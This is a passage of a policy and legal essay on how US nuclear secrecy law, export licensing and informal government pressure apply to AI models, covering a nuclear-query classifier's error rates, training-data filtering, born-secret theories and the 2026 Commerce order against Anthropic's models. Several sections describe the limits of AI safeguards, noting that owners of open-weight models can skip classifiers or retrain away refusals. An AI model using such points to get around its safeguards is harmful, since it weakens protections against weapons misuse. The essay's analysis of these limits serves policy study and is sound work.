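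These figures probably make the classifier look worse than it is, because most conversations have nothing to do with nuclear technology and the classifier is unlikely to mistake a recipe or a holiday plan for weapons research. Suppose instead that only one conversation in 1,000 concerns anything nuclear, and that the 1% rate applies only to those. A million conversations would then produce about ten false flags alongside the nine or ten real ones. The classifier's usefulness therefore depends largely on its false-alarm rate in real traffic, which Anthropic hasn't published.

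A second check also helps. If Anthropic's summarising tool cleared 99% of the 10,000 false flags in the first example without clearing any real ones, about 100 false flags would remain, and roughly one in twelve of all the remaining flags would be real. A small team could review that many conversations. Suspending accounts or reporting people to the authorities based on the first flag alone would be unreasonable, since nearly all the people flagged would be students, engineers or people following the news.

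The rate of missed conversations is also uncertain, because the test prompts may be easier to recognise than real conversations. Anthropic and NNSA wrote the harmful prompts to be clear examples, and Axios reports that synthetic prompts were used for both training and testing. The 94.8% figure therefore measures how well the classifier recognises the kind of conversation its designers had in mind. Compilation is probably harder to recognise because each fact may be harmless by itself, a problem classification officers have always faced.

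### Removing knowledge from training data

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the research group EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute trained models on data from which they had filtered information related to biological weapons. Compared with models trained on unfiltered data, these models knew much less about the subject, performed about as well on others, and resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material. But they could still use the information if someone supplied it in a prompt.

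The Frontier Model Forum considers filtering promising but calls its effectiveness an open research question. Much of the physics behind nuclear weapons also applies to reactors and medical equipment, so a model trained without any of it couldn't help nuclear engineering students. A narrower filter needs a list of the documents to remove, and the US government is reluctant to provide one. It still withholds the bibliography of the Nth Country Experiment, even though every publication in it was openly available.

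A capable model might also work out what the filter removed. Dobson and Selden designed a credible weapon without secret documents because they were good physicists. A model that can solve open problems in physics may be able to reconstruct some missing steps from general principles alone. Filtering should work better against experimental results, which a model can't derive as easily. But many of the results that matter most for making fissile material were never public, so they shouldn't be in the training data anyway.

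Filtering has the advantage that its effects stay with the model. A classifier like Anthropic's is separate software that runs on the company's own computers and examines conversations between users and the model. The company can improve the classifier, review what it flags and close accounts. When a developer instead publishes a model's weights, people can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't see their conversations. The weights don't include the classifier, and even if the developer supplies one, users decide whether to switch it on.

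Training a model to refuse dangerous questions changes its weights, so a downloaded copy keeps the refusals. But the copy's owner can weaken them with further training. Missing knowledge is harder to restore, because the owner needs some idea of what is missing and then has to find the material and teach it to the model.

The timing of tests matters more for an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. If NNSA finds a serious problem in a model that runs only on a company's computers, the company can change the model or withdraw it for everyone. Once the weights are public, the developer can correct future versions, but people who have already downloaded the model can keep using the old one.

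## Whether nuclear secrecy law covers what an AI system writes

Congress wrote the Atomic Energy Act for people who hold documents. No court is known to have applied it to an AI system, and there is no publicly known case of the government enforcing it against an AI developer. Zhang and Henderson, two researchers at Princeton, think it probably applies anyway. They argue that a chatbot's instructions for a nuclear bomb may well count as communicating Restricted Data, and that there is a "high chance" of liability even if the answer draws only on public sources. They make a strong case that the text would be secret, but a weaker one that anyone would have broken the law.

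### Whether the answer is Restricted Data

The Act defines Restricted Data by its subject, regardless of who produced it, so "all data" on weapon design could include a paragraph written by a language model. Where the information in that paragraph came from matters more than whether a model or a physicist wrote it.

| What the answer contains | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Facts the government has declassified | Not Restricted Data |
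| Classified facts that someone leaked | Still Restricted Data |
| Unclassified facts that together reveal a secret | Can be Restricted Data under the Department of Energy's rules on association and compilation |
| A secret the model worked out from general physics | Restricted Data from the start, if courts accept the born-secret doctrine |

Zhang and Henderson rely mainly on the case against The Progressive, in which the government argued that the danger came from combining public concepts. The last row may matter more now that models can solve open problems in physics, because the government would not need that argument in that situation.

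The definition doesn't require the data to be correct either. Read literally, it would make even a chatbot's mistaken bomb design secret. There is a reason to classify mistaken designs, absurd as it sounds, because classifying only the correct ones would reveal which ones were correct.

The department's procedure, a written decision by the Secretary or Deputy Secretary, was manageable for SILEX, a single enrichment process. It would be unworkable for a chatbot service that answers millions of questions a day, unless the department could treat the answers as already covered by its existing classification guides.

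### Who communicates it

The main offence in the U.S. Code applies to "whoever" possesses, controls or has access to Restricted Data and "communicates, transmits, or discloses" it to someone else. An AI model is not a legal person, so a prosecutor would have to charge either the company behind it or the user.

If the model runs on the company's computers, the company is the more natural defendant, because its machines send the answer to the customer. But its staff have probably never seen the answer, which may have existed for only a few seconds before the customer read it. Courts have not decided whether the company possesses or controls the answer in that case.

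A user who receives Restricted Data in an AI system's answer commits a crime only if they mean to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. That would cover an engineer working for a foreign weapons programme but not a curious student. A user who posts the answer online also communicates it and could commit the main offence if they had reason to expect harm.

When someone runs an open-weight model at home, the answer can stay on their computer, in which case nobody has communicated it to anyone. As Quist reads the Act, it doesn't forbid people to create Restricted Data. The developer only published the weights, perhaps a year earlier, and a case against it would depend on whether the weights themselves contained a secret.

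### What the developer has to know

An outsider commits the main offence only if they intend harm or have "reason to believe" that the data "will be utilized" to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Zhang and Henderson suggest that AI companies' own statements may provide some of the evidence against them. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic wrote that it believed the industry was "substantially closer" to real risks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A judge who followed Warren's approach might not need such statements, since Warren more or less inferred the publisher's state of mind from the danger of the information.

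This stretches the law a long way. A company can expect that models will be dangerous in general without having reason to believe that a particular answer will reach someone who will use it against the United States. Treating public warnings as proof would also penalise companies for studying the risk, and so discourage them from studying it. The government would have a much better case if officials had told a developer that its model was revealing a secret and the developer had kept offering the model unchanged.

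The separate offence for government staff and contractors requires no harmful purpose. The U.S. Code applies it to contractors of any federal agency and doesn't limit it to data they received through government work, so it could cover an AI company that sells chatbot subscriptions to the Department of Agriculture. But the contractor must "knowingly" communicate the data, which is difficult to prove if no employee read the answer, and the penalty is only a modest fine.

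### When the weights hold the secret

Zhang and Henderson's boldest suggestion is that an open-weight model might itself be born secret. If training encodes nuclear information in the weights and the public can retrieve it, the whole model, or perhaps only the weights that encode the information, may be Restricted Data from that moment. If the developer can stop the model from revealing the information, for instance by filtering its answers, they think perhaps only the answers would be secret.

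The offence could cover an AI model, because it applies to any "plan, model, instrument, appliance, note, or information involving or incorporating Restricted Data". Congress presumably meant a physical model in 1954, but the file of numbers that makes up an AI model can be "information".

The distinction based on filters is harder to defend. Information is normally Restricted Data because of its content, so locking a secret drawing in a good safe doesn't make it unclassified. If the weights contain a secret, they should contain it on the company's own computers too. A court that accepted the theory for open-weight models might therefore have to accept it for every capable model, including private ones.

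Identifying the weights that contain the secret information would also be difficult, because a model's knowledge of a subject is usually spread across many weights. A developer can't remove a fact from a model as cleanly as an editor can cut a paragraph from an article.

Retrieving information is also different from working it out. Livermore gave Dobson and Selden clearances because any weapon they designed would be secret, but nobody classified the physics they already knew. By the same reasoning, a model that can derive a secret from general principles doesn't contain Restricted Data until it has done so. Zhang and Henderson recognise that AI systems capable of independent research raise the separate question of when their synthesis of information becomes classified.

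If a court accepted that published weights were Restricted Data, everyone who had downloaded them would have classified information. Wide distribution would not declassify the weights, and the government would have no realistic way to recover the copies.

### Asking a court to stop a release

Under the U.S. Code, the government can seek an injunction against someone who "is about to engage" in a violation of the Act or of a regulation or order made under it. Zhang and Henderson add that the Energy Secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to evaluate a model's answers. An injunction would still require an impending violation, so unless the department had first issued a valid rule or order, the government would face the same uncertainties about communication and intent.

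An enforced scheme for classifying AI research would also raise First Amendment problems. Mark and Scher, whose 2025 paper considers proposals to license AI models and classify AI research, describe such a scheme as a classic prior restraint. They apply a demanding standard from the Pentagon Papers case, which requires that publication "will surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Releasing a model would rarely meet that standard, because someone would still have to ask the right questions, recognise the correct answers, obtain fissile material and build the weapon before any damage followed.

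Mark and Scher found only one ruling on born secrets and free speech, Warren's, and it doesn't bind other courts. They argue that Warren had direct evidence of what a hydrogen bomb could do, whereas AI had not demonstrated comparable destruction when they wrote. This objection matters less for nuclear information from a chatbot, since the feared damage would still come from a bomb.

Lawyers disagree about how much of an AI system is speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to give a model's answers some protection, because people use models to express themselves and because listeners also have rights. They think the case for protecting weights is weaker, since people don't discuss trillions of numbers one at a time. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, similarly describes weights as mainly instructions for machines. An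 essay in Lawfare argues instead that language models are a form of "pure speech" and that rules on them should have to pass strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than it needs to.

Government restrictions on speech can sometimes survive even strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government bar a group from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist organisations, without proof that an attack was imminent. They also cite a 2008 case in which a federal court in Arizona upheld an engineer's indictment for illegally exporting nuclear simulation software, despite his argument that code is speech.

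It would be especially difficult for a court to block the release of a model's weights without restricting more speech than necessary. Warren's injunction applied only to the disputed passages of Morland's article, and the magazine could have published the rest. A model has no passages to delete, so an order meant to prevent a few dangerous answers would also block millions of harmless ones.

Using licensing to get around these cases would raise other problems. Mark and Scher think licensing rules that depend on what a model can say should set clear standards, require prompt decisions, provide access to the courts and make the government justify each refusal. Vagle would build First Amendment protections into any licensing of model weights, whether or not the weights count as speech.

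The Energy Department would also need legal authority. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide questions of major economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency can restrict the release of open-weight models in general. But the Atomic Energy Act gives the department clear authority over nuclear secrets. The department could therefore more easily defend action against one model known to reveal a secret than a rule requiring every developer to seek its approval.

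### What happens to state laws

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of large AI models liable for certain catastrophes, including mass casualties from nuclear weapons. The governor vetoed it. Zhang and Henderson think the Atomic Energy Act might have displaced parts of the bill anyway. Under the doctrine of field pre-emption, federal law can exclude state law from a whole subject, even where the two don't conflict. They point out that the Act has no savings clause, a provision that preserves other laws.

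But one section of the U.S. Code comes close to being one. It provides that the offences concerning Restricted Data "shall not exclude the applicable provisions of any other laws". Congress may have been thinking of other federal laws, such as the Espionage Act, and the section doesn't mention the states. Even so, the section makes the case for displacing state law less straightforward than Zhang and Henderson suggest.

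The Supreme Court has also allowed states some room in a field that federal regulators dominate. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), it held that federal control of nuclear safety did not prevent a jury from awarding punitive damages under state law over a worker's plutonium contamination. The ruling gives more support to state laws that make AI developers pay damages after a disaster than to laws that restrict in advance what nuclear information their models may reveal.

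Congress could settle the matter by overriding state AI laws more generally. A draft bill from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would create a national framework for AI, according to WLF (2026), the blog of a conservative legal foundation. President Trump had also called for a single national standard in a December 2025 executive order.

### Testing for secrets without revealing them

A developer that wants to obey the law must first find out whether its model reveals secrets. Staff without clearances can't judge that on their own, and officials can't simply tell them.

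Suppose a small developer sends the Department of Energy 100 answers its model gave about weapon design. If officials mark three as secret, the developer learns which three deserve attention. If they classify all 100, they reveal much less, but the developer can't tell what to fix.

Even a yes or no can reveal a lot if the developer can keep asking. If exactly one of the 100 answers is secret and officials say only whether a batch contains it, the developer could find it in at most seven rounds by submitting half of the remaining answers each time. Officials would need to limit repeated submissions, or test the model themselves and report very little. NNSA's classifier avoids part of the problem because Anthropic received signs of a worrying conversation instead of a list of correct answers.

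Zhang and Henderson accept that private talks with the government may work for a handful of large companies. For everyone else, they want clear thresholds and a regular testing process that cover open-weight models and systems that could reconstruct secrets through their own research. This would be fairer to small developers, but public thresholds could reveal which information matters. The department already limits even its unclassified classification guides to people who need them.

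Formal rules could also arrive late. According to Mark and Scher, White House review of a proposed rule can take up to 90 days, public comment usually takes another 30 to 60, and review of the final rule can take 90 more. Together, these steps can take seven or eight months, not counting the time to write the rule. Exceptions for military matters and emergencies might shorten the process.

Going to court, like marking an answer, can confirm that the information is accurate. In the case against The Progressive, scientists complained that the government's own filings had tacitly confirmed Morland's work. If the government sued over an open-weight model that people had already downloaded, every foreign weapons programme would learn which model to examine. Mark and Scher note that officials often deal with leaks administratively because a trial can expose more secrets. The government might therefore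 prefer a quiet request to a lawsuit, so the lack of public cases doesn't prove that it has left AI developers alone.

Zhang and Henderson end by questioning whether restricting information is the right approach. They suggest that if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps concentrate on later steps. For nuclear weapons, that would mainly mean keeping people from getting fissile material.

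### Cryptography and secrecy by request

Events in late 2026 showed how officials might handle dangerous AI discoveries in a field without a born-secret law. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, was alarmed. The Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies agreed.

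Reuters' anonymous sources went further, saying in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November. The agency was also considering security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptographic work at AI companies, and a right to see important findings first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The NSA disputes that it asked for a pause, according to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026).

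Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed part of the story in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic 2026), saying that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and were withholding their methods. They were also strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. But they defended continued testing, citing a cryptographer's warning that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

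This oversight resembles the Atomic Energy Commission's requests to Scientific American and the centrifuge companies more than a prosecution. A few large companies that want good relations with the government have strong reasons to cooperate, whatever the law requires. VandeHei also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and that it was not entirely clear why officials kept this oversight secret. Officials can use such informal power quickly, but outsiders have little to challenge in court. It also has less influence over a foreign laboratory or a small group that publishes its model weights and wants nothing from the US government.

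Critics told Reuters that the restrictions would fail for this reason. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, said foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. One of the sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The other source said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reported similar opposition among large companies and independent experts.

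Temporary silence makes more sense for cryptography than for nuclear weapons, because defenders can use the time to replace weak encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to newer standards in the first half of 2027. No similar repair would make a bomb design harmless, so a nuclear secret may need protection indefinitely. But officials' silence matters more for nuclear claims. Researchers can often check a code-breaking method by running it, while someone with an AI system's bomb design has no such easy test and would learn a great deal if an official confirmed it.

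## Whether export licensing can control access to AI models

An informal request to stop research works only if companies comply. Export law lets the US government compel them, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used it to stop foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models.

### A rule for model weights

In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It capped exports of advanced computer chips to many countries. It also put the weights of the most advanced closed models (those with private weights) on the Commerce Department's control list, but exempted open-weight models. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that nobody can practically contain weights once a developer has published them.

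The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as rescinded, while the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing it. Companies did not have to follow the rule in either case.

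Even if the government had enforced it, the rule would have controlled only model weights. It would not have applied to someone abroad who typed questions into a chatbot, because that person would not have received any weights.

### The order to Anthropic

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional abilities in cybersecurity, including hacking. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the government their most advanced models before release. Soon after Anthropic released Fable 5, a model for the general public, and the more capable Mythos 5, Amazon reportedly told officials about a weakness in Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

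The government feared that people would use the models for cyberattacks. The dispute was not about nuclear know-how.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the weakness was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and exposed only minor problems that the government already knew about and that other companies' public models shared.

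Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. This applied to foreign persons abroad, in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Kahn (2026) reported that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone late that evening.

Anthropic said it couldn't separate foreign customers from American ones at short notice. A reactor company can check the nationality of each engineer it hires, but a chatbot company has far more customers and usually knows much less about them. The nationality rule therefore led Anthropic to shut the models off for everyone worldwide, including Americans. Reddie suggests that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic.

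Commerce relaxed the order two weeks later, in a second letter dated 26 June. Lutnick let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Mayer Brown, Anthropic described the organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" with the government, but reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time".

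On 30 June, after eighteen days, the department dropped the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Customers began regaining access on 1 July, and Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

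### How an "is informed" letter works

The Commerce Department normally controls a product by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter. It can also send an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The letter takes effect immediately, and the department doesn't have to ask for public comments first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

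Those letters usually concerned particular customers. Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person in the world, which Just Security called unprecedented. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, says this letter was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

The letter cited two provisions:

- Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.
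- A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

Section 744.22 fits part of the government's concern, since foreign intelligence services would presumably like a model good at hacking. But it is hard to see how a rule about specific countries could justify requiring a licence for a Canadian or a Dane. Harvard Law Review also points out that the letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would enable.

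The provision on emerging technologies has no such list of countries, so it suits a worldwide order better, but it has procedural requirements. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of the House of Representatives asked whether the department had followed the Act's process for consulting other agencies and notifying the public. They also asked whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

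Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a congressional hearing in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy Departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler said the bureau doesn't necessarily consult them about "is informed" letters. He denied that the government had acted because of a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, and said the government had made its own assessment of the risks.

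A private letter is useful in an emergency, when publishing a rule would take months and might draw attention to the danger. But it gives other companies no standard to follow. Under Part 810, a reactor company can at least look up whether a country is on the approved list and which factors the Energy Secretary will consider.

### Exporting the weights

Whether the order was lawful depends largely on what Anthropic was considered to be exporting. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities: the weights, use of the running model, and the model's answers.

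Export law fits model weights best, because sending them to a laboratory abroad would be much like sending a set of drawings. According to the Harvard Law Review, letting a foreign employee handle them in the United States would probably also count as an export, known as a "deemed export".

Anthropic keeps its models' weights on computers it controls, and its customers never receive them. An export control on weights would therefore mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government, and make it harder for American companies to recruit abroad.

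There is also some doubt about how to classify weights. The deemed export rule covers technology and source code, but not object code, the version of a program that a computer runs and people can't easily read. The 2025 rule classed weights as technology, but a company could argue that they are closer to object code, since they are numbers that mean little to a reader. If a court agreed, foreign employees in the United States could work with the weights without a licence.

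### Using a model from abroad

The June order extended well beyond the weights to anyone who used the models. For such use to count as an export, Commerce would have to show that a customer who sends a question and gets an answer has received the model's technology.

The regulations make it difficult to control access to AI models through export licensing. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, a company releases technology or source code when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals it, or when people exchange it in speech or writing. According to Harvard Law Review, the bureau said in 2016 that neither "merely seeing an item briefly" nor merely having potential access is necessarily a release. Someone who uses Fable 5 sees its answers but not its weights, design or source code.

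Commerce had also told cloud computing companies for years that remote use was outside its rules. It gave this advice in three opinions:

- In 2009 it decided that renting out computing capacity over the internet was not subject to the regulations, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) later recalled.
- In 2011 it considered foreign technicians who maintain a cloud company's servers. It decided that the company doesn't make a deemed export of its customers' files by giving them that job, according to Learn Export Compliance. The company may still need a licence if the technicians see other controlled technology.
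- In 2014 it said that letting someone use controlled software only in the cloud, without downloading it, was not an export of the software to that person, as DeButts (2014) explains.

Companies relied on these opinions, and Mayer Brown found all three still on the bureau's website after the June order. The opinions are advice rather than regulations, so the department could change its position. But the government would find it awkward to tell a judge that remote use is an export while still publishing opinions that it isn't.

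The House also seems to have thought the existing law was too narrow. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce control foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The bill was still pending when Commerce wrote to Anthropic. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that Commerce needs new authority, but this is fairly weak evidence, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have.

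Commerce's best reply would probably concern distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If customers can copy much of what a model does this way, using the model is less clearly different from receiving it.

Harvard Law Review answers the distillation argument by comparing distillation to reverse engineering. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, but the regulations don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The distillation argument is also a poor reason to ban ordinary use. A lawyer who asks for help with a contract isn't copying the model, and a company could limit unusually heavy use instead of blocking every foreigner.

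The Treasury Department has broader powers under a different law, and its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But that law bars the government from restricting "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. According to the Harvard Law Review, neither export licensing nor sanctions law clearly supports an order like the one Anthropic received.

### Answers as controlled technology

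Rozenshtein's other possibility avoids the problem of release because the customer receives the model's answer. An answer containing what someone needed to make controlled hacking software could be controlled technology, and sending it abroad could be an export in the same way as emailing a manual.

This theory fits the wording of the regulations better than the theory about access, but it doesn't match what Commerce did. The letter required a licence for the models and did not mention particular answers. According to Mayer Brown, it did not identify any item that the models were needed to develop, produce or use. Most answers, such as a translated poem, are unrelated to any controlled item.

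Rozenshtein writes that to defend a complete ban on this basis, the government would have to present it as a precaution. It would argue that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the model from giving answers that contain controlled information, so the only safe choice was to stop foreigners from using it. The dispute between the two sides was over whether that was true. Harvard Law Review adds that answers the model hasn't yet written look like the "potential access" that Commerce has said is not a release.

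### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June in a federal court in Washington. Its product depends on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). The company asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction to block its enforcement.

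Legion argues, among other things, that Commerce exceeded the authority Congress gave it and that the model and its answers may count as informational materials.

No ruling in the case has been reported. The department dropped the licence requirement a week after Legion sued, so the judge may find there is nothing left to decide, as the Amsterdam appeals court did when Erasmus challenged the need for a licence that Fouchier had already received. Legion could reply that the government might impose such a requirement again. Kessler's testimony to Congress supports that argument, since he said companies now know that the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

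Courts are also often reluctant to review export decisions. In the dispute over files for 3D-printed guns, the Ninth Circuit held that Congress had not allowed courts to review the government's decision. A claim that officials went beyond the law altogether, or violated the Constitution, might have a better chance. Until a court rules on such a claim, Commerce can send a similar letter to another company, which will have to obey it or risk prosecution.

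### A nuclear answer from public sources

The three theories would affect nuclear know-how very differently. Suppose a student in Brazil asks an American chatbot about a dual-use machine tool, and the chatbot compiles its answer from textbooks, journal articles and manufacturers' public websites.

| What counts as the export | Would the student's question need a licence? | Does it matter that the sources are public? |
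|---|---|---|
| The weights | No, because they stay on the company's computers | No |
| Use of the model | Yes, if Commerce has put that model under control | No, because the model itself is not public |
| The answer | Only if it contains controlled technology that nobody has published | Yes, because published information is exempt |

The exemption therefore covers the compiled answer if the answer is what counts as the export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* also exempts the contents of published patents and what universities teach in their regular courses. The rules don't withdraw the exemption when public facts are compiled, so the student can receive them all together, however much time this saves.

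If use of the model is the export, the exemption doesn't apply, because the government is controlling the model rather than the information. Commerce could then block an answer available in any library. This is the only one of the three theories that would let export law stop an AI system from compiling public facts, but it has weak support in the regulations. It would also restrict much more than nuclear questions, since the student would lose the model's help with everything else.

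A question about enrichment or reactor design would usually go to the Department of Energy, because the Commerce rules don't apply to technology that the department alone controls under Part 810. Both sets of rules exempt public information, but neither exemption covers Restricted Data, so a weapon design compiled from public sources could still be secret.

A model's answer is harder to classify if it contains something new. A calculation the model does for one customer isn't published, even if every input came from a public source. Part 810 can already cover an engineer's unpublished analysis of public documents, and the same reasoning could apply to a model's analysis. A more capable model would then need licences more often, because more of its output would be new.

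Such a rule would be hard for any company to follow. Before showing each answer, the company would have to work out which parts were already public, whether the rest was needed for a controlled item, and where the customer came from. The model may be unable to distinguish statements it learned from a published source from those it derived.

The existing rule against supporting a foreign nuclear weapons programme without a licence would be easier to apply. It could cover an AI company that knowingly helped such a programme, even if the help consisted of public information. According to Learn Export Compliance, cloud companies don't have to police what customers do on their servers, but they remain responsible for activity they know about.

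An AI company that screens conversations for nuclear content may know more about its customers' activities than an ordinary cloud company does. A single classifier warning probably wouldn't show that the company knew about a weapons project, but it could hardly claim ignorance if its staff had reviewed a customer's conversations and found one. This gives companies a reason not to screen or review conversations. A rule protecting companies that screen carefully and report what they find would reduce the problem.

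### Models that anyone can download

An order like the one in June can work only if a company can switch the model off. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce these risks, but only "at the right chokepoints".

Export licensing could most obviously apply before a developer publishes a model's weights. Only the developer has them at that point, and Commerce could require a license by sending it an "is informed" letter. But publication would normally end the control. Commerce had to write a special exception to keep computer files for making guns under control after people posted them, and it might need another for weights. Developers would probably challenge the new exception as a restriction on speech, as Bernstein did with the controls on encryption code.

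Export licensing could also target computing power. Training an advanced model takes large numbers of specialised chips, which are physical goods that customs officers can inspect. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, observes that export controls have historically worked far better on physical goods than on software and data. But a foreign developer who can't buy chips may be able to rent time on them, and Commerce's 2009 opinion put rented computing capacity outside the regulations. The Remote Access Security Act is partly meant to address such rentals.

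Chip controls are less effective after a model has been trained, because running a model takes much less computing power than training it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote about running Qwen 3.8, a Chinese open-weight model, on a laptop. A model of that size is much weaker than Fable 5. But if a later model of the same size were good enough to help with weapons work, its users wouldn't need a data centre that a government could watch or cut off.

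Chinese models are also largely outside American export law. The regulations cover goods, software and technology in the United States, American products anywhere, and some foreign products that contain or depend on American technology. The Commerce Department could try to apply the last category to Chinese models trained on American chips. But a Chinese developer could ignore the department, and once the weights were online, the exemption for published information would still be an obstacle to controlling them.

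According to Tech Policy Press, some administration officials have suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. Export controls are an odd choice for models that are entering the United States. The government's separate powers over foreign communications technology that threatens national security could fit better. Those powers might keep American companies from using a Chinese model, but they would not stop an engineer in a third country from using one to get help with a bomb.

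Strict controls on American open-weight models could also push universities, start-ups and governments that can't afford to build their own models towards Chinese ones, according to an essay in Just Security. According to another essay there, developers would have to check who their users are, which would defeat the purpose of open release while doing little about misuse inside the United States.

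These are good objections to controlling open-weight models in general, but they are weaker if an American model is clearly more dangerous than anything available from China. Holding it back would delay the spread of its abilities until a foreign developer caught up, much as export controls on enrichment equipment have delayed some weapons programmes. The delay would be short, because Chinese models are only months behind.

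### The secret testing framework

Trump's executive order of 2 June directed agencies to set up a voluntary system for testing the most advanced AI models. Developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get it early. The order stated that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

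The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but had not published it by mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". The government sets the standards, influences who gets a model first and decides when the public can have it. Any company that considers refusing knows what happened to Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* had made a similar argument soon after the June order.

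OpenAI's behaviour supports this view. On 26 June, two weeks after Lutnick's first letter, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch but officials had asked for the limited one. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. OpenAI complied without receiving an order, which it could at least have challenged in court.

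It's less certain that fear of export controls was the reason. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, to keep good relations with a major customer or because it shared the government's concerns about hacking. Developers have also asked for official checks. Days before the June letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block models with unacceptable risks, provided there were protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

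Conner also accepts that the government may sometimes need to stop a release, and that its action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He objects to the secrecy and the lack of legal limits. Officials could favour one company over another, or demand changes to a model's political content, without anyone outside finding out. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, but with public disclosure and a right to go to court.

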